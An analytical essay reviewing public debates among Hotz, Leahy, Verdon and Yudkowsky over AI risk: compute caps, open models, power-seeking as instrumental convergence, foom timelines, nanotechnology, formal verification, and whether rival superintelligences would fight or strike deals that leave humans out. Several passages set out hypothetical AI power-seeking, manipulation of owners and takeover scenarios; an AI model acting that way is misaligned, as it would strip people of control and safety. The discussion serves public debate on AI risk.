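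The exchange weakened Hotz's general claim. He admitted that his position was extreme and that governments solve some problems to everyone's benefit. Later he accepted that he, Leahy and Scarfe could agree not to destroy the planet, and that such agreements could work among groups up to Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 people one person can know well. Leahy thought he could get many more to sign. Such an agreement would restrict its members but would hardly be tyrannical, since they would be giving up the freedom to build a doomsday machine.

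Hotz has a better case on enforcement. Inspectors can watch a limited number of buildings if a dangerous AI needs an enormous datacentre, but they have to watch everybody if it can run on a home computer. Leahy suspected that far better algorithms might exist, and that with them a human-level system might need no more computing power than a phone. That possibility makes AI more frightening, but it also makes the policing he wanted more intrusive. Buterin drew the same connection, writing that only a world government able to stop every small group that has a few graphics chips could prevent superintelligence permanently.

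Leahy then asked whether Hotz would still want to distribute power widely if anyone could use kitchen tools to build a device that destroyed the universe, with no possible defence. Hotz answered that in such a world we are dead whatever we do. He reasoned that if attack beats defence, no policy can save us, and if defence can hold, openness is best, so we should choose openness. Leahy thought policy could help, because people might coordinate well enough to keep the device from being built, or at least delay it until humanity had spread into space. Hotz replied that this would take an unbelievable degree of tyranny and that he would rather die. His objection had shifted from whether restriction could work to whether it was worth the tyranny, and many people who want to survive would choose differently.

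### Would a cap on computing power prevent domination?

Leahy wanted a temporary limit on the computation that anyone could use to train a model. Hotz surprised him by agreeing with the general idea, but thought the proposed limit was far too low. He compared GPT-4 to a fast freelancer hired online, and said he would start to worry when someone could repeat all of human civilisation's thinking in a 24-hour training run. He was also reassured that language models learn from human writing. He would be more scared of a system as capable as GPT-4 that had learned from a few simple rules, as game-playing programs do, and Leahy agreed.

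Leahy gave two reasons for a low limit. First, with all of humanity at stake, he thought it reasonable to pause for a few years to understand how intelligence grows with scale. Second, he said companies were building AI in "the dumbest possible way", so better methods might achieve much more with the same computation. He argued that people today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but are far more dangerous because they have learned better ways of thinking. Likewise, he could not rule out that a system with excellent methods of reasoning would outwit humanity using no more computation than GPT-3 or GPT-4.

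Hotz objected that caution only makes sense if waiting is safe. With so many nuclear weapons ready to fire, he thought the world could blow up at any minute. His driver-assistance company, comma, had taught him to think about baselines. If a device is involved in one accident instead of five, it makes no sense to ban it because of the one. This is a fair way to judge a device with accident statistics, but nobody has comparable figures for AI. Later in the debate, Hotz accepted that humanity would eventually discover a doomsday device, and sooner with AI, which suggests that AI raises the baseline risk.

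Hotz proposed limiting each organisation to a share of global computing power, perhaps 20 percent, instead of a fixed amount, and said he would support a law to that effect. He wanted to prevent the equivalent of a cryptocurrency's 51 percent attack, in which someone who controls more than half of the network's computing power can rewrite the record of who owns what.

Hotz's limit on shares and Leahy's limit on quantity address different dangers. Under Hotz's rule, no company could dominate the others, but all of them could train ever larger models as the world made more chips. If a model becomes uncontrollable above a certain size, five organisations with a fifth of the chips each could all build one. Leahy's rule would stop them for a while, provided he set the limit low enough. It would create a dominant power only if it exempted somebody, such as an army. The two rules are compatible,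 but both require an authority that can count the world's chips and stop anyone who cheats, so Hotz's proposal needs some of the powers he feared.

Leahy thought Hotz's rule was sensible as long as everyone had similar software and attack was no easier than defence. He doubted that either condition held. He had trained large models, and said the companies had techniques that open-source developers lacked. He also believed that more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they had the right software.

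More than 70 percent of one part of the Ethereum network once depended on a single program, Prysm, but its share later fell below 45 percent. Buterin credited the change to people seeing the danger and working together to reduce it, not to the market. Hotz, who hopes for a lasting balance of power, can take encouragement from this because no government forced the change, but it also supports Leahy's view that keeping power divided takes deliberate coordination.

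Leahy then asked what Hotz would do if they discovered a powerful new algorithm in a basement. Hotz said he would publish it at once on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because otherwise federal agents would come and take it. He did not believe that one discovery could make AI a million times better, and he thought a tenfold improvement would leave the balance of power mostly intact. Leahy replied that a tenfold improvement might be enough to produce an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and that a thousand copies of it could then improve the algorithm again, soon turning a small advantage into a large one.

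Hotz granted that publication would also give the algorithm to people who want humanity to die. He pointed out that terrorists use the encrypted messaging app Signal, and that he and Leahy both still considered it a great benefit to the world. Society can absorb the limited damage a terrorist can do with Signal, but the comparison fails if a single misuse of the algorithm could kill everyone. Hotz thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that the government was more likely to do it than any group of fanatics.

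### Do powerful optimisers seek power?

Near the end, Leahy returned to why he expected a superintelligence to be dangerous even if nobody wanted it to be. He claimed that powerful optimisers, systems that search for the actions that best achieve their goals, seek power by default.

Hotz at first rejected this. People want power, he said, because their ancestors spent billions of years in a fight to the death. He argued that engineers build AI under different pressures, so an AI that sought power would most likely do so because a human had given it that goal.

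Leahy answered with an analogy to chess. Nobody tells a chess program to collect queens, but it would normally exchange a pawn for a queen if it could, because a queen can do everything a pawn can and more. He argued that power is similarly useful for most goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence, so an AI that is good at planning would seek power even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

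Hotz accepted this answer to his point about evolution. "I shouldn't have challenged that," he said, and he called power-seeking inevitable in an optimiser. But in the chess example, the system has a goal and plans many moves ahead to reach it. Hotz did not expect power-seeking to emerge from GPT-style models, though he thought people would later build algorithms that sought power. His concession therefore applied to future systems and left open whether the AI of 2023 was already on that path.

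Hotz then turned from whether an AI would seek power to whether it would get any. He said he was a powerful optimiser himself, yet people constantly thwarted him. Leahy thought that Hotz would succeed if he were a hundred times smarter. Hotz replied that this was true only if nobody else was that smart. He said an AI that much smarter than today's defences could take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but the attack would fail if Azure had an equally good AI proving mathematically that its security worked. Hotz's case now depended on rival AIs holding one another back, which he and Yudkowsky would soon debate at greater length.

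Early in the debate, Hotz imagined an AI in his room that was on his side against a hostile world. He also said that alignment wasn't a hard problem for anyone who owned the computer and ran the software. Leahy asked why a power-seeking AI wouldn't simply manipulate the person it was supposed to protect. When Leahy challenged him to make a language model from Meta completely immune to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), Hotz said he couldn't, but that this was a different problem, since a loyal friend can still be fooled. Leahy thought the distinction was useful, but added that it can be hard to tell whether a system failed through disloyalty or lack of skill.

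But Hotz also said that he did not believe in AI alignment at all, since nobody can confine a stronger intelligence or say which human values it should follow. He proposed to treat AI as an equal, lobby for its rights and hope for the best. He said an AI would resent people who tried to confine it, but would have little reason to kill a friend who had nothing it wanted. Leahy replied that an AI would not care how nice anyone was to it unless somebody had worked out how to make it care, and that even a friendly human takes up space and needs food. Hotz said he could fend for himself, and would be ready to die when he no longer could.

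Leahy admired Hotz for following his position to its conclusion, but the position is more coherent as a personal creed than as a policy. Hotz wanted everyone to have an AI for protection, which works only if the AIs are loyal to their owners. If kindness is the only way to make them loyal, everyone's safety depends on a guess about how machines respond to kindness. Hotz's only evidence for that guess was the way children treat their parents.

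### Verdon's case for growth

Verdon wanted openness for a more ambitious reason. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he explains that effective accelerationism aims to speed up progress, as measured by the "scope and scale of civilization". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the movement's main beliefs: everything good comes from growth, free markets organise a technological society best, and intelligence and energy use should feed each other without limit. The paper mainly criticises the movement for leaving a 21st-century technology to an 18th-century economic system.

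Verdon bases part of this on physics. The Crooks fluctuation theorem compares the probability that a process runs forwards with the probability that it runs in reverse. In simplified form,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(S/k),

where S is the entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. Because the relation is exponential, a process that produces even slightly more entropy is much harder to undo. Verdon infers that matter tends to organise itself into forms that are good at using up free energy, the energy available to do work, and that life and civilisation are examples. Competition then selects the companies and institutions that grow best, and central control gets in the way.

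Leahy told Verdon repeatedly that he was confusing "is" with "ought". Even if the universe favours growth, it does not follow that people should. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a critical review on LessWrong, reconstructs one of these exchanges. Leahy says he values friendship, Verdon answers that evolution made him value it, and Leahy objects. The reviewer thought Leahy was using a fancy phrase to discredit his opponent, but Leahy was right about the logic. Evolution may explain why people love their friends without giving them a reason to care about evolution instead. One commenter who agreed with Leahy still wished he had explained the mistake as soon as Verdon made it, because listeners could easily miss it.

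Verdon had just said that e/acc was about maximising free energy when Leahy also asked whether e/acc should want to collapse the false vacuum. Physicists have speculated that empty space might not be in its most stable state. If it fell into a more stable one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, release a huge amount of energy and destroy everything in its path. The reviewer called the question bad faith, because anyone's values look absurd if an opponent pushes them to the limit. A person who wants to stop AI could equally be accused of wanting human extinction, since that would stop AI too.

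A commenter gave a good reason for thinking the question fair. When people say they value something, listeners normally allow for sensible exceptions, but Verdon claimed to have taken his value from an equation, which has none. Others pointed out that he had probably misspoken and meant using up free energy faster, and that nobody could harness the energy from a collapsing vacuum anyway. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz notes that Verdon admitted at least once that growth and free energy were not his only ultimate values. This means he doesn't have to want to destroy the universe, but he also can't use physics to work out how much growth to give up for safety, and has to argue for speed in the same way as everyone else.

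The e/acc manifesto declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". If machines replaced humanity and built a larger civilisation, the movement's measure of progress would go up. Leahy wanted to know whether Verdon would call that a good outcome.

Mowshowitz found Verdon hard to pin down in general because Verdon would make a moderate claim, switch to a much stronger one, and then return to the moderate version with a phrase like "all we are saying is". Mowshowitz agreed with many of the moderate claims but thought the strong ones were false.

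### Should the plans for an F-16 be open source?

Leahy pressed Verdon on whether the blueprints for an F-16 fighter should be open source, then asked the same about an AI that could design an F-16. The reviewer found this exasperating, but Leahy later explained that he had been looking for a crux. If someone would publish a technology even assuming it was dangerous, arguing about how dangerous AI is would not change their mind. Leahy said more than one opponent had taken that position.

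The investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen had a similar quarrel a month after the debate came out. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reported it under the question "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Hotz had already responded to this kind of comparison by telling Leahy that a nuclear bomb can only destroy, whereas intelligence might let people live forever or settle the galaxy. Leahy replied that a general intelligence could also invent any possible weapon.

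The F-16 is a poor test, because a terrorist with the blueprints would still need a factory, an airfield and a trained pilot. A commenter on the review suggested comparing machine guns with viruses instead. Privately owned machine guns do not threaten civilisation, because governments have a hundred for every one in private hands. But a laboratory can make a virus cheaply, while treating each patient takes a lot of labour and often fails. Whether publication is safe depends on this difference in cost between attack and defence, which can vary from one use of AI to another.

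Leahy's main argument against Verdon was about technology in general. He said the world is "non-ergodic", meaning that a good average outcome doesn't help someone who can die only once. A civilisation that keeps taking deadly risks, with no plan to stop or to remove the dangers, eventually dies. For example, if each new technology carries a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. After five hundred, it is below 1 percent.

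The conclusion follows if the risk never falls, but a civilisation can survive indefinitely if each technology also makes the next one safer and the risk shrinks fast enough. Verdon's supporters can point out that industrial technology has so far done far more good than harm and has not destroyed the world. Leahy replied that whether nuclear war broke out had twice depended on one person's decision. The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

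Verdon agreed that society should improve its policies and institutions, but thought it was far too early to do this for AI. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. The reviewer thought it reasonable not to have an answer yet, and compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. A commenter preferred to compare it to a comet with a 10 percent chance of hitting Earth in a century, which people would start preparing for immediately. Leahy's argument shows that Verdon needed a way to recognise danger in time, but not that the danger had already arrived. Leahy spent little of the three hours on evidence about AI itself.

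### What would they do about institutions?

Leahy and Verdon talked about institutions and regulation for more than half an hour, and neither had much confidence in existing institutions. Leahy said he did not trust them with very powerful technology and wanted to hold it back until people had built better ones. Verdon feared that badly run institutions would make bad rules and concentrate power, so he preferred to let competition replace them. But Leahy's plan relied on the institutions he distrusted to enforce the pause while others improved them, and Verdon's also required someone to keep competition within limits.

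Leahy tried to make that last point with a thought experiment about violence. One sympathetic commenter thought it could be taken as a veiled death threat. Verdon objected calmly during the debate but later accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz rejected the accusation. He thought Leahy was describing the ordinary state monopoly on force, which lets people compete in business without killing their rivals, but he still considered the example a mistake.

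Buterin took a position between the two, which he called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of everyone else, and did not assume that all progress would do this on its own. Verdon later debated him on the a16z crypto show, where they discussed open hardware and whether to slow AI down.

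### Does wide access favour defenders?

Hotz and Verdon both wanted a balance of power in which widely available AI keeps attackers in check. Hotz was less certain of this than his conclusions suggest. In his opening statement, he said that cryptography favours the defender and nuclear bombs favour the attacker, but that it was unclear which side AI favours. His most convincing example was a modest one, a personal AI that would filter out the clever spam that Google's filter missed.

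Since then, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says the gap has held steady at about six months for several years. If the leading companies had safe models and a dangerous open one was on its way, they would have about six months to warn people and prepare. In *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, the blogger apenwarr (2026) thinks open models are catching up faster than many people expected. Both could be right, depending on whether they measure the gap in months or in ability. When progress speeds up, a model that stays six months behind can fall further behind in ability.

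The six-month lag between leading and open models complicates both sides' arguments. Restricting only the leading companies would not keep a capability from the public for long, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But open models have not made everyone equal either, because the leaders always have something that others lack, and a company with more chips can run many more copies of its models.

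AI now helps defenders in computer security, as Hotz hoped. In another post from the same conference, apenwarr (2026) writes that AI finds bugs, writes fixes and optimises code in open-source projects faster than people can review the changes, and expects AI to take over the reviewing. In the interview *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the investor Ben Horowitz calls open models critical for security and warns about a few laboratories dominating the field. His firm invests in technology companies, so he has a financial interest in the question.

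However, attackers can use the same skill to find bugs and exploit them. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, so an attacker who arrives later may find nothing. But once software is in use, defenders have to install each fix on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine without it. Wide access is therefore likely to help a well-run cloud company more than a hospital with old computers. Apenwarr's observation is about how quickly AI can repair code, but the number of successful attacks would better show whether attackers or defenders are winning.

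Even if defenders clearly won in computer security, that would not show they could win in biology, because human bodies can't be updated overnight the way software can. Today's models also don't show what would happen if one AI were far ahead of all the others. A six-month lead is small if AI improves gradually, but it could be decisive if AI improves itself very quickly. Hotz was sure that improvement would be gradual, and he defended that view against Yudkowsky twelve days after debating Leahy.

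## Would superintelligences arrive slowly and fight each other? Hotz against Yudkowsky

Hotz came to the debate with Yudkowsky prepared to argue against foom. He had already granted recursive self-improvement and orthogonality, and foom was his main remaining point of disagreement. Yudkowsky asked him how much faster and more capable than people AI would have to be before humanity was doomed. Hotz asked when it would happen. They returned to timing repeatedly over the next hour and a half, and at the end they still disagreed about whether they had reached an agreement.

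### Why they talked past each other about speed

Hotz thought doom required a series of events, so people would be safe if he could rule out any one of them, and foom seemed to him the least likely. Yudkowsky considered foom one of several routes to doom. Each time he said that it wasn't a crux, Hotz thought he was conceding the point. In his closing remarks Hotz said again that they had dismissed a foom within ten years. Yudkowsky answered that he still disagreed with Hotz about it, but that his conclusion didn't depend on it.

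They were also trying to answer different questions. Yudkowsky wanted to establish where AI development ends. He said this was much easier to predict than the date or the order in which AI would gain its abilities. On timing, he would say only that he expected human-level AI within their lifetimes. Hotz wanted to know what people should do and when. About eleven minutes in, he said the date matters for deciding when to shut AI down. Later he said politicians would rightly ask whether superintelligence was one year away, or ten, or a thousand.

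Yudkowsky answered that nobody will know exactly when dangerous AI is about to arrive. That is a good argument against planning to stop at the last moment, but a government can't use it to decide how early to stop. In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the viewer agrees with Hotz that timing is important, but accuses him of reasoning that because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, it must be decades off.

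About 43 minutes in, they came closest to agreeing on the question that divided them. Hotz said that a slow advance would give people time to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said that it would not go that slowly, and that he had seen the people working on the problem and they were not going to solve it. Speed matters to his argument, but only relative to the speed of alignment research. On Bankless he had said that researchers could succeed with 50 years and unlimited retries. By that estimate, people would have a reasonable chance if AI took 65 years to overtake humanity and failures along the way were small enough to learn from. The blogger Daniel Miessler summed up Hotz's main argument as "we have time", and thought it was wrong.

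Hotz was confident that no superintelligence would arrive within ten years. When Yudkowsky asked how he knew, he conceded that prediction is hard and said that in 2015 he had predicted self-driving cars would take more than ten years, but Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix by the time of the debate. Hotz then allowed that AI might surpass people at every task within ten years, including designing AI and manipulating people, though he wouldn't be surprised if it took fifty. Most people would call such a system a superintelligence, but Hotz evidently reserved the word for something far more powerful. The two men might therefore disagree about whether he was right even in August 2033, when his ten years run out.

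Hotz also doubted that a gap in intelligence had to be fatal. He said that a person with a computer is already far beyond a person alone, and that companies and governments are superintelligences people have learned to live with. Yudkowsky disagreed that companies are superintelligent, because outsiders can often point out their mistakes. The two also argued about a chess game that Garry Kasparov played against thousands of people voting on their moves.

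Yudkowsky confirmed that he wanted an international centre to control AI chips. He and Hotz agreed that this sounded terrifying, but Yudkowsky would have accepted it anyway.

### Sixty-five years or twelve?

The next day Hotz, writing as geohot, set out the numbers behind his confidence. He measured computing power in zettaflops, where one zettaflops is 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. He credited all the machines in the world with 2 zettaflops and all the people with 160,000, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for each of eight billion brains. The machines therefore had to grow by a factor of 80,000. Since

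log₂(80,000) ≈ 16.3,

they needed about 16 doublings. Factories were adding roughly 0.5 zettaflops a year, which would double the total in four years. If production then kept growing in proportion, the machines would catch up in about 65 years, around 2088.

The four-year doubling time was far too long, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, 16.3 doublings take about 12 years. This estimate covers new chips, whereas Hotz was counting everything already installed, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the installed total eventually grows at the same rate. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the installed total has grown about 3.3 times a year since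 2022.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Time for 16.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| All machines, by Hotz's estimate | 4 years | 65 years |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 12 years |
| All AI chips installed, since 2022 | 7 months | 9.5 years |

Hotz badly underestimated how much computing power chip factories could produce. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equal to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s in the third quarter of 2026. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI training, so those shipments came to about 2 zettaflops, as much as Hotz had attributed to all the computers on Earth three years earlier.

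But the twelve-year figure is also an extrapolation, and there are reasons to doubt it. Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Electricity is a harder constraint. Matching Hotz's 160,000 zettaflops would take 160 billion H100s, which would draw about 112 terawatts at 700 watts each. Humanity currently uses around 20 terawatts from all energy sources. The machines can't catch up on Hotz's measure unless chips also become far more efficient.

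The measure is the weakest part of the calculation. About half an hour into the debate, Yudkowsky agreed that people have more total computing power than machines but called the comparison misleading, because people combine their thinking poorly. Eight billion people do not add up to a mind eight billion times as powerful as one person's. In his post, Hotz said it was unclear whether people or machines work together better and treated the two as equal.

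The calculation also assumes that danger begins when machines match all of humanity. Suppose that ten thousand researchers do most of the work of advancing AI. By Hotz's figures, their brains perform 0.2 zettaflops, a tenth of what he thought machines already had in 2023. So the hardware to replace them already existed, and only the software was missing. Counting operations also leaves out improvements in how well chips run AI. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reported that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold.

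Hotz ended his post by discussing the economy, which doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth. He noted that machines were multiplying about ten times faster than the human population ever had, and concluded that an economy run by machines would double about every two years, which sounded "awesome" to him. But the factor of ten comes from comparing the machines' four-year doubling time with the 35 years the human population needed at its fastest, so it doesn't apply to the economy's 23 years. If the economy grew in step with the machines, it would double every four years by his figures and perhaps every nine months by Epoch AI's. He wrote that doubling every day would be scary, but didn't say what he would think of doubling every nine months.

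During the debate, Yudkowsky had asked what this growth would be for. He was happy for most things to grow without limit, but not weapons, viruses or computer chips. He thinks a fast-growing economy of machines is good only if the machines want something that includes people.

### How close is the brain to the physical limit?

Hotz suggested that the brain might already compute about as efficiently as physics allows. If so, no machine could be vastly better per watt, which would give him another reason to expect slow progress. Yudkowsky called Hotz's view biologically implausible and put the gap between the brain and the physical limit at a factor of about a million. They argued over the numbers for several minutes without settling the question, partly because they never agreed on what they were counting.

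The limit in question comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it could erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or nearly 7 × 10²¹, bits a second. Hotz said in the debate that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second. If each operation erases a single bit, the brain uses about 670,000 times the minimum energy, which is 5.8 orders of magnitude and agrees with Yudkowsky.

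But a computer operation usually involves much more than one bit. Multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip erases many intermediate results, and the gap shrinks with each additional bit counted per operation.

| Bits erased per operation | Brain's energy use compared with the minimum | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 670,000 times | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6,700 times | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 67 times | 1.8 |
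| 67,000 | 10 times | 1 |

So the same brain, power and 10¹⁶ operations can yield an answer anywhere between one and six. The number of operations is also uncertain, and if it is actually 10¹⁴, every gap in the table becomes a hundred times larger.

Practical computers also need more energy than Landauer's minimum to switch reliably despite thermal noise and to send signals along wires. A brain could be near the limit for that kind of machine but far from the thermodynamic limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum. Hotz mentioned it in his post but was unsure whether it would ever work.

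Even if Hotz was right about efficiency, that would not show much about danger, because the limit applies to energy per operation and a machine can use more energy. He explained in the same post that bigger brains would have used more power than they were worth to our ancestors, but a datacentre doesn't have to find its own power. If chips became as efficient as brains and no better, a one-gigawatt datacentre could run the equivalent of 50 million brains. At the H100's efficiency, about 350 times worse than the brain's on Hotz's figures, it could run about 140,000, ignoring the power for cooling.

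### Are nanobots and perfect code too hard to find?

An hour into the debate, Hotz asked how exactly everyone would die and whether diamond nanobots would be involved. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would of course use nanotechnology, but that listeners who found this unbelievable could ignore it because his argument worked without it. Hotz called designing nanobots a hard search problem. When Yudkowsky pressed him on how he knew it was hard, Hotz kept answering that it couldn't be done.

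geohot gave a better argument in writing. Search and optimisation "are not magic, they are just hard", he wrote. People accept that a superintelligence could not crack keys for AES, a standard cipher, so they should also accept that it would struggle to design a nanobot at the first attempt. Guessing an AES key is certainly hard. The shortest kind has 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and a computer that tried 10²¹ of them a second would need about ten billion years to go through them all.

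The comparison fails because cryptographers design ciphers to defeat search. Only one key works, and unless the cipher has a mathematical flaw, a guess with one wrong digit looks no closer than any other wrong guess. But many designs for a molecular machine might work, and a protein that half works can be a step towards one that works well. Natural selection, which cannot plan, produced bacteria through such steps.

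Yudkowsky brought up bacteria late in the debate, when Hotz dismissed self-replication as a pipe dream. Hotz was surprised that an AI would use biology instead of silicon, and said this was not the usual foom story. Bacteria prove that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone could design a deadly new kind without many rounds of experiment. Hotz was attacking that second claim when he wrote of "one-shotting" a nanobot.

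Both men cited AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hotz pointed out that it had learned from existing measurements and had not worked out the shapes from quantum theory. Yudkowsky replied, describing the same fact, that it had needed only existing measurements and no new experiments. AlphaFold shows that old data can answer many new questions, but predicting a protein's shape is a smaller task than designing a machine that survives and copies itself outdoors. Neither man estimated how large the search for a nanobot design is, so the claim that it is hard rested on intuition.

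Hotz's argument about biological weapons was more successful. He said that Covid had not killed everyone and that it would be difficult to kill every last person with a disease. Yudkowsky agreed about that method, and said he preferred not to explain how he would kill everyone. Hotz also said humanity had been through worse, and Yudkowsky asked whether it had fought off waves of alien invasions.

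There is now newer evidence on Hotz's other example of a hard search, code that a computer has proved correct. In the languages Lean and Coq (now called Rocq), an author writes a proof along with a program or theorem, and a small checker confirms every step. Hotz wrote that programmers rarely use these languages because it is harder to search for programs in them, not because of any weakness in human programmers.

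By 2026 AI systems were searching there on a large scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof took 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, human mathematicians had begun a multi-year project with the same aim.

The following month Anthropic extended this to ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that machines run, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, which used to take experts years. The proofs run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of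 Proofs* (2026), and a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). On either figure, the search Hotz considered so hard has become routine for AI.

Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* why proofs would suit language models. These models often write confident nonsense, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. A failed proof also shows where the reasoning broke down, whereas a cipher gives someone searching for its key no clues.

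Hotz also predicted that computers would go on writing bugs, because anyone who writes none is working too slowly and will lose to a competitor. That prediction has held up better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions on Claude's guarantee that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error. The guarantee covers 239 specified entry points to the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library that meets this standard can still calculate the wrong answer.

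Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles adds that even the most admired verified systems, such as the compiler CompCert, have had bugs, and that people should say which properties of a program have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that a team combining AI models with expert guidance has extended the guarantees to the more common x86 chips, which most servers use, with a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program.

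The success of these proofs helps Hotz more than it hurts him, because he told Leahy that an AI could prove Microsoft's cloud secure, and doing so depends on the kind of search he later described as hard.

### Could two superintelligences trust each other?

Near the end, Hotz said they had found the crux of their disagreement. He believed that superintelligences could not trust one another and would fight forever. Yudkowsky expected them to reach an agreement that left people out. He compared superintelligences to suns, and humans and helpful AIs to planets and moons that would be insignificant beside them.

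His reason was that war wastes resources. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for the same territory, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 percent, so each can expect 40 percent. Splitting the territory evenly without fighting would give each 50 percent. Yudkowsky said that sufficiently smart minds would always find such a deal, unless one of them could exterminate the other.

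Hotz objected that neither side could trust the other to keep it. He had in mind the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, written as A's score and then B's, it looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

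If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both defect and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated. For two AIs, cooperating might mean honouring a truce, and defecting might mean launching a surprise attack.

The result changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a paper by Yudkowsky and five colleagues, studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because then no proof exists that a defector will cooperate.

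It is less obvious what happens when one FairBot meets another. Each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and let □P mean "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove □P → P, it can prove P itself. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
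2. Each FairBot would find it and learn that the other will cooperate.
3. Each would then cooperate, as its rule requires, so P would be true.
4. The formal system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. The proof therefore exists, both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

The FairBots in this argument can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. In 2016 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who also worked on AI safety, proved a version of the theorem for programs that stop after a fixed amount of searching. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

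Hotz knew about this research and rejected it as a guide to real AI. In his post he was "99% sure" that no two complex systems with limited time could do what it described. He expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside a neural network, and he couldn't see how one could prove anything about another's behaviour. He also pointed out that the result requires the players to reveal their source code, and wrote that this was the last thing he would do in a negotiation.

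He is right that nobody can prove such things about programs in general. The 2026 proofs don't change this, because they concern ordinary software with a precise standard to meet, and nobody has defined "will keep its promises" that precisely for a neural network. Yudkowsky doubted that superintelligences would stay inscrutable, at least to one another, and expected that they could rewrite themselves.

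Two AIs may be able to negotiate without showing each other their own workings. Each could write a small, simple program to negotiate for it and submit the program to a neutral computer that outputs only the verdict. These programs would be easy to prove things about, and an AI that can write millions of lines of checked proof should have little trouble writing one.

Making both sides obey the verdict is harder. An AI could submit an honest negotiator, accept the deal and attack anyway. It could also show its rival one program while running another. Secure hardware can help, since phones already contain chips that verify their software, but both sides have to trust whoever makes it. One AI could also test the other's hardware by sending it a program that takes ten seconds on a known type of chip and twenty on anything imitating it. A correct answer after ten and a half seconds would suggest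 that the program had run on the real chip, unless the rival had secretly built a faster one.

Hotz's objection is strongest here, and the FairBot theorems do not answer it because they assume that each player sees the code the other is really running. In the debate, Yudkowsky said only that superintelligences would have every reason to find a solution and would be smart enough to find one. That may be true, but listeners have to take it on trust.

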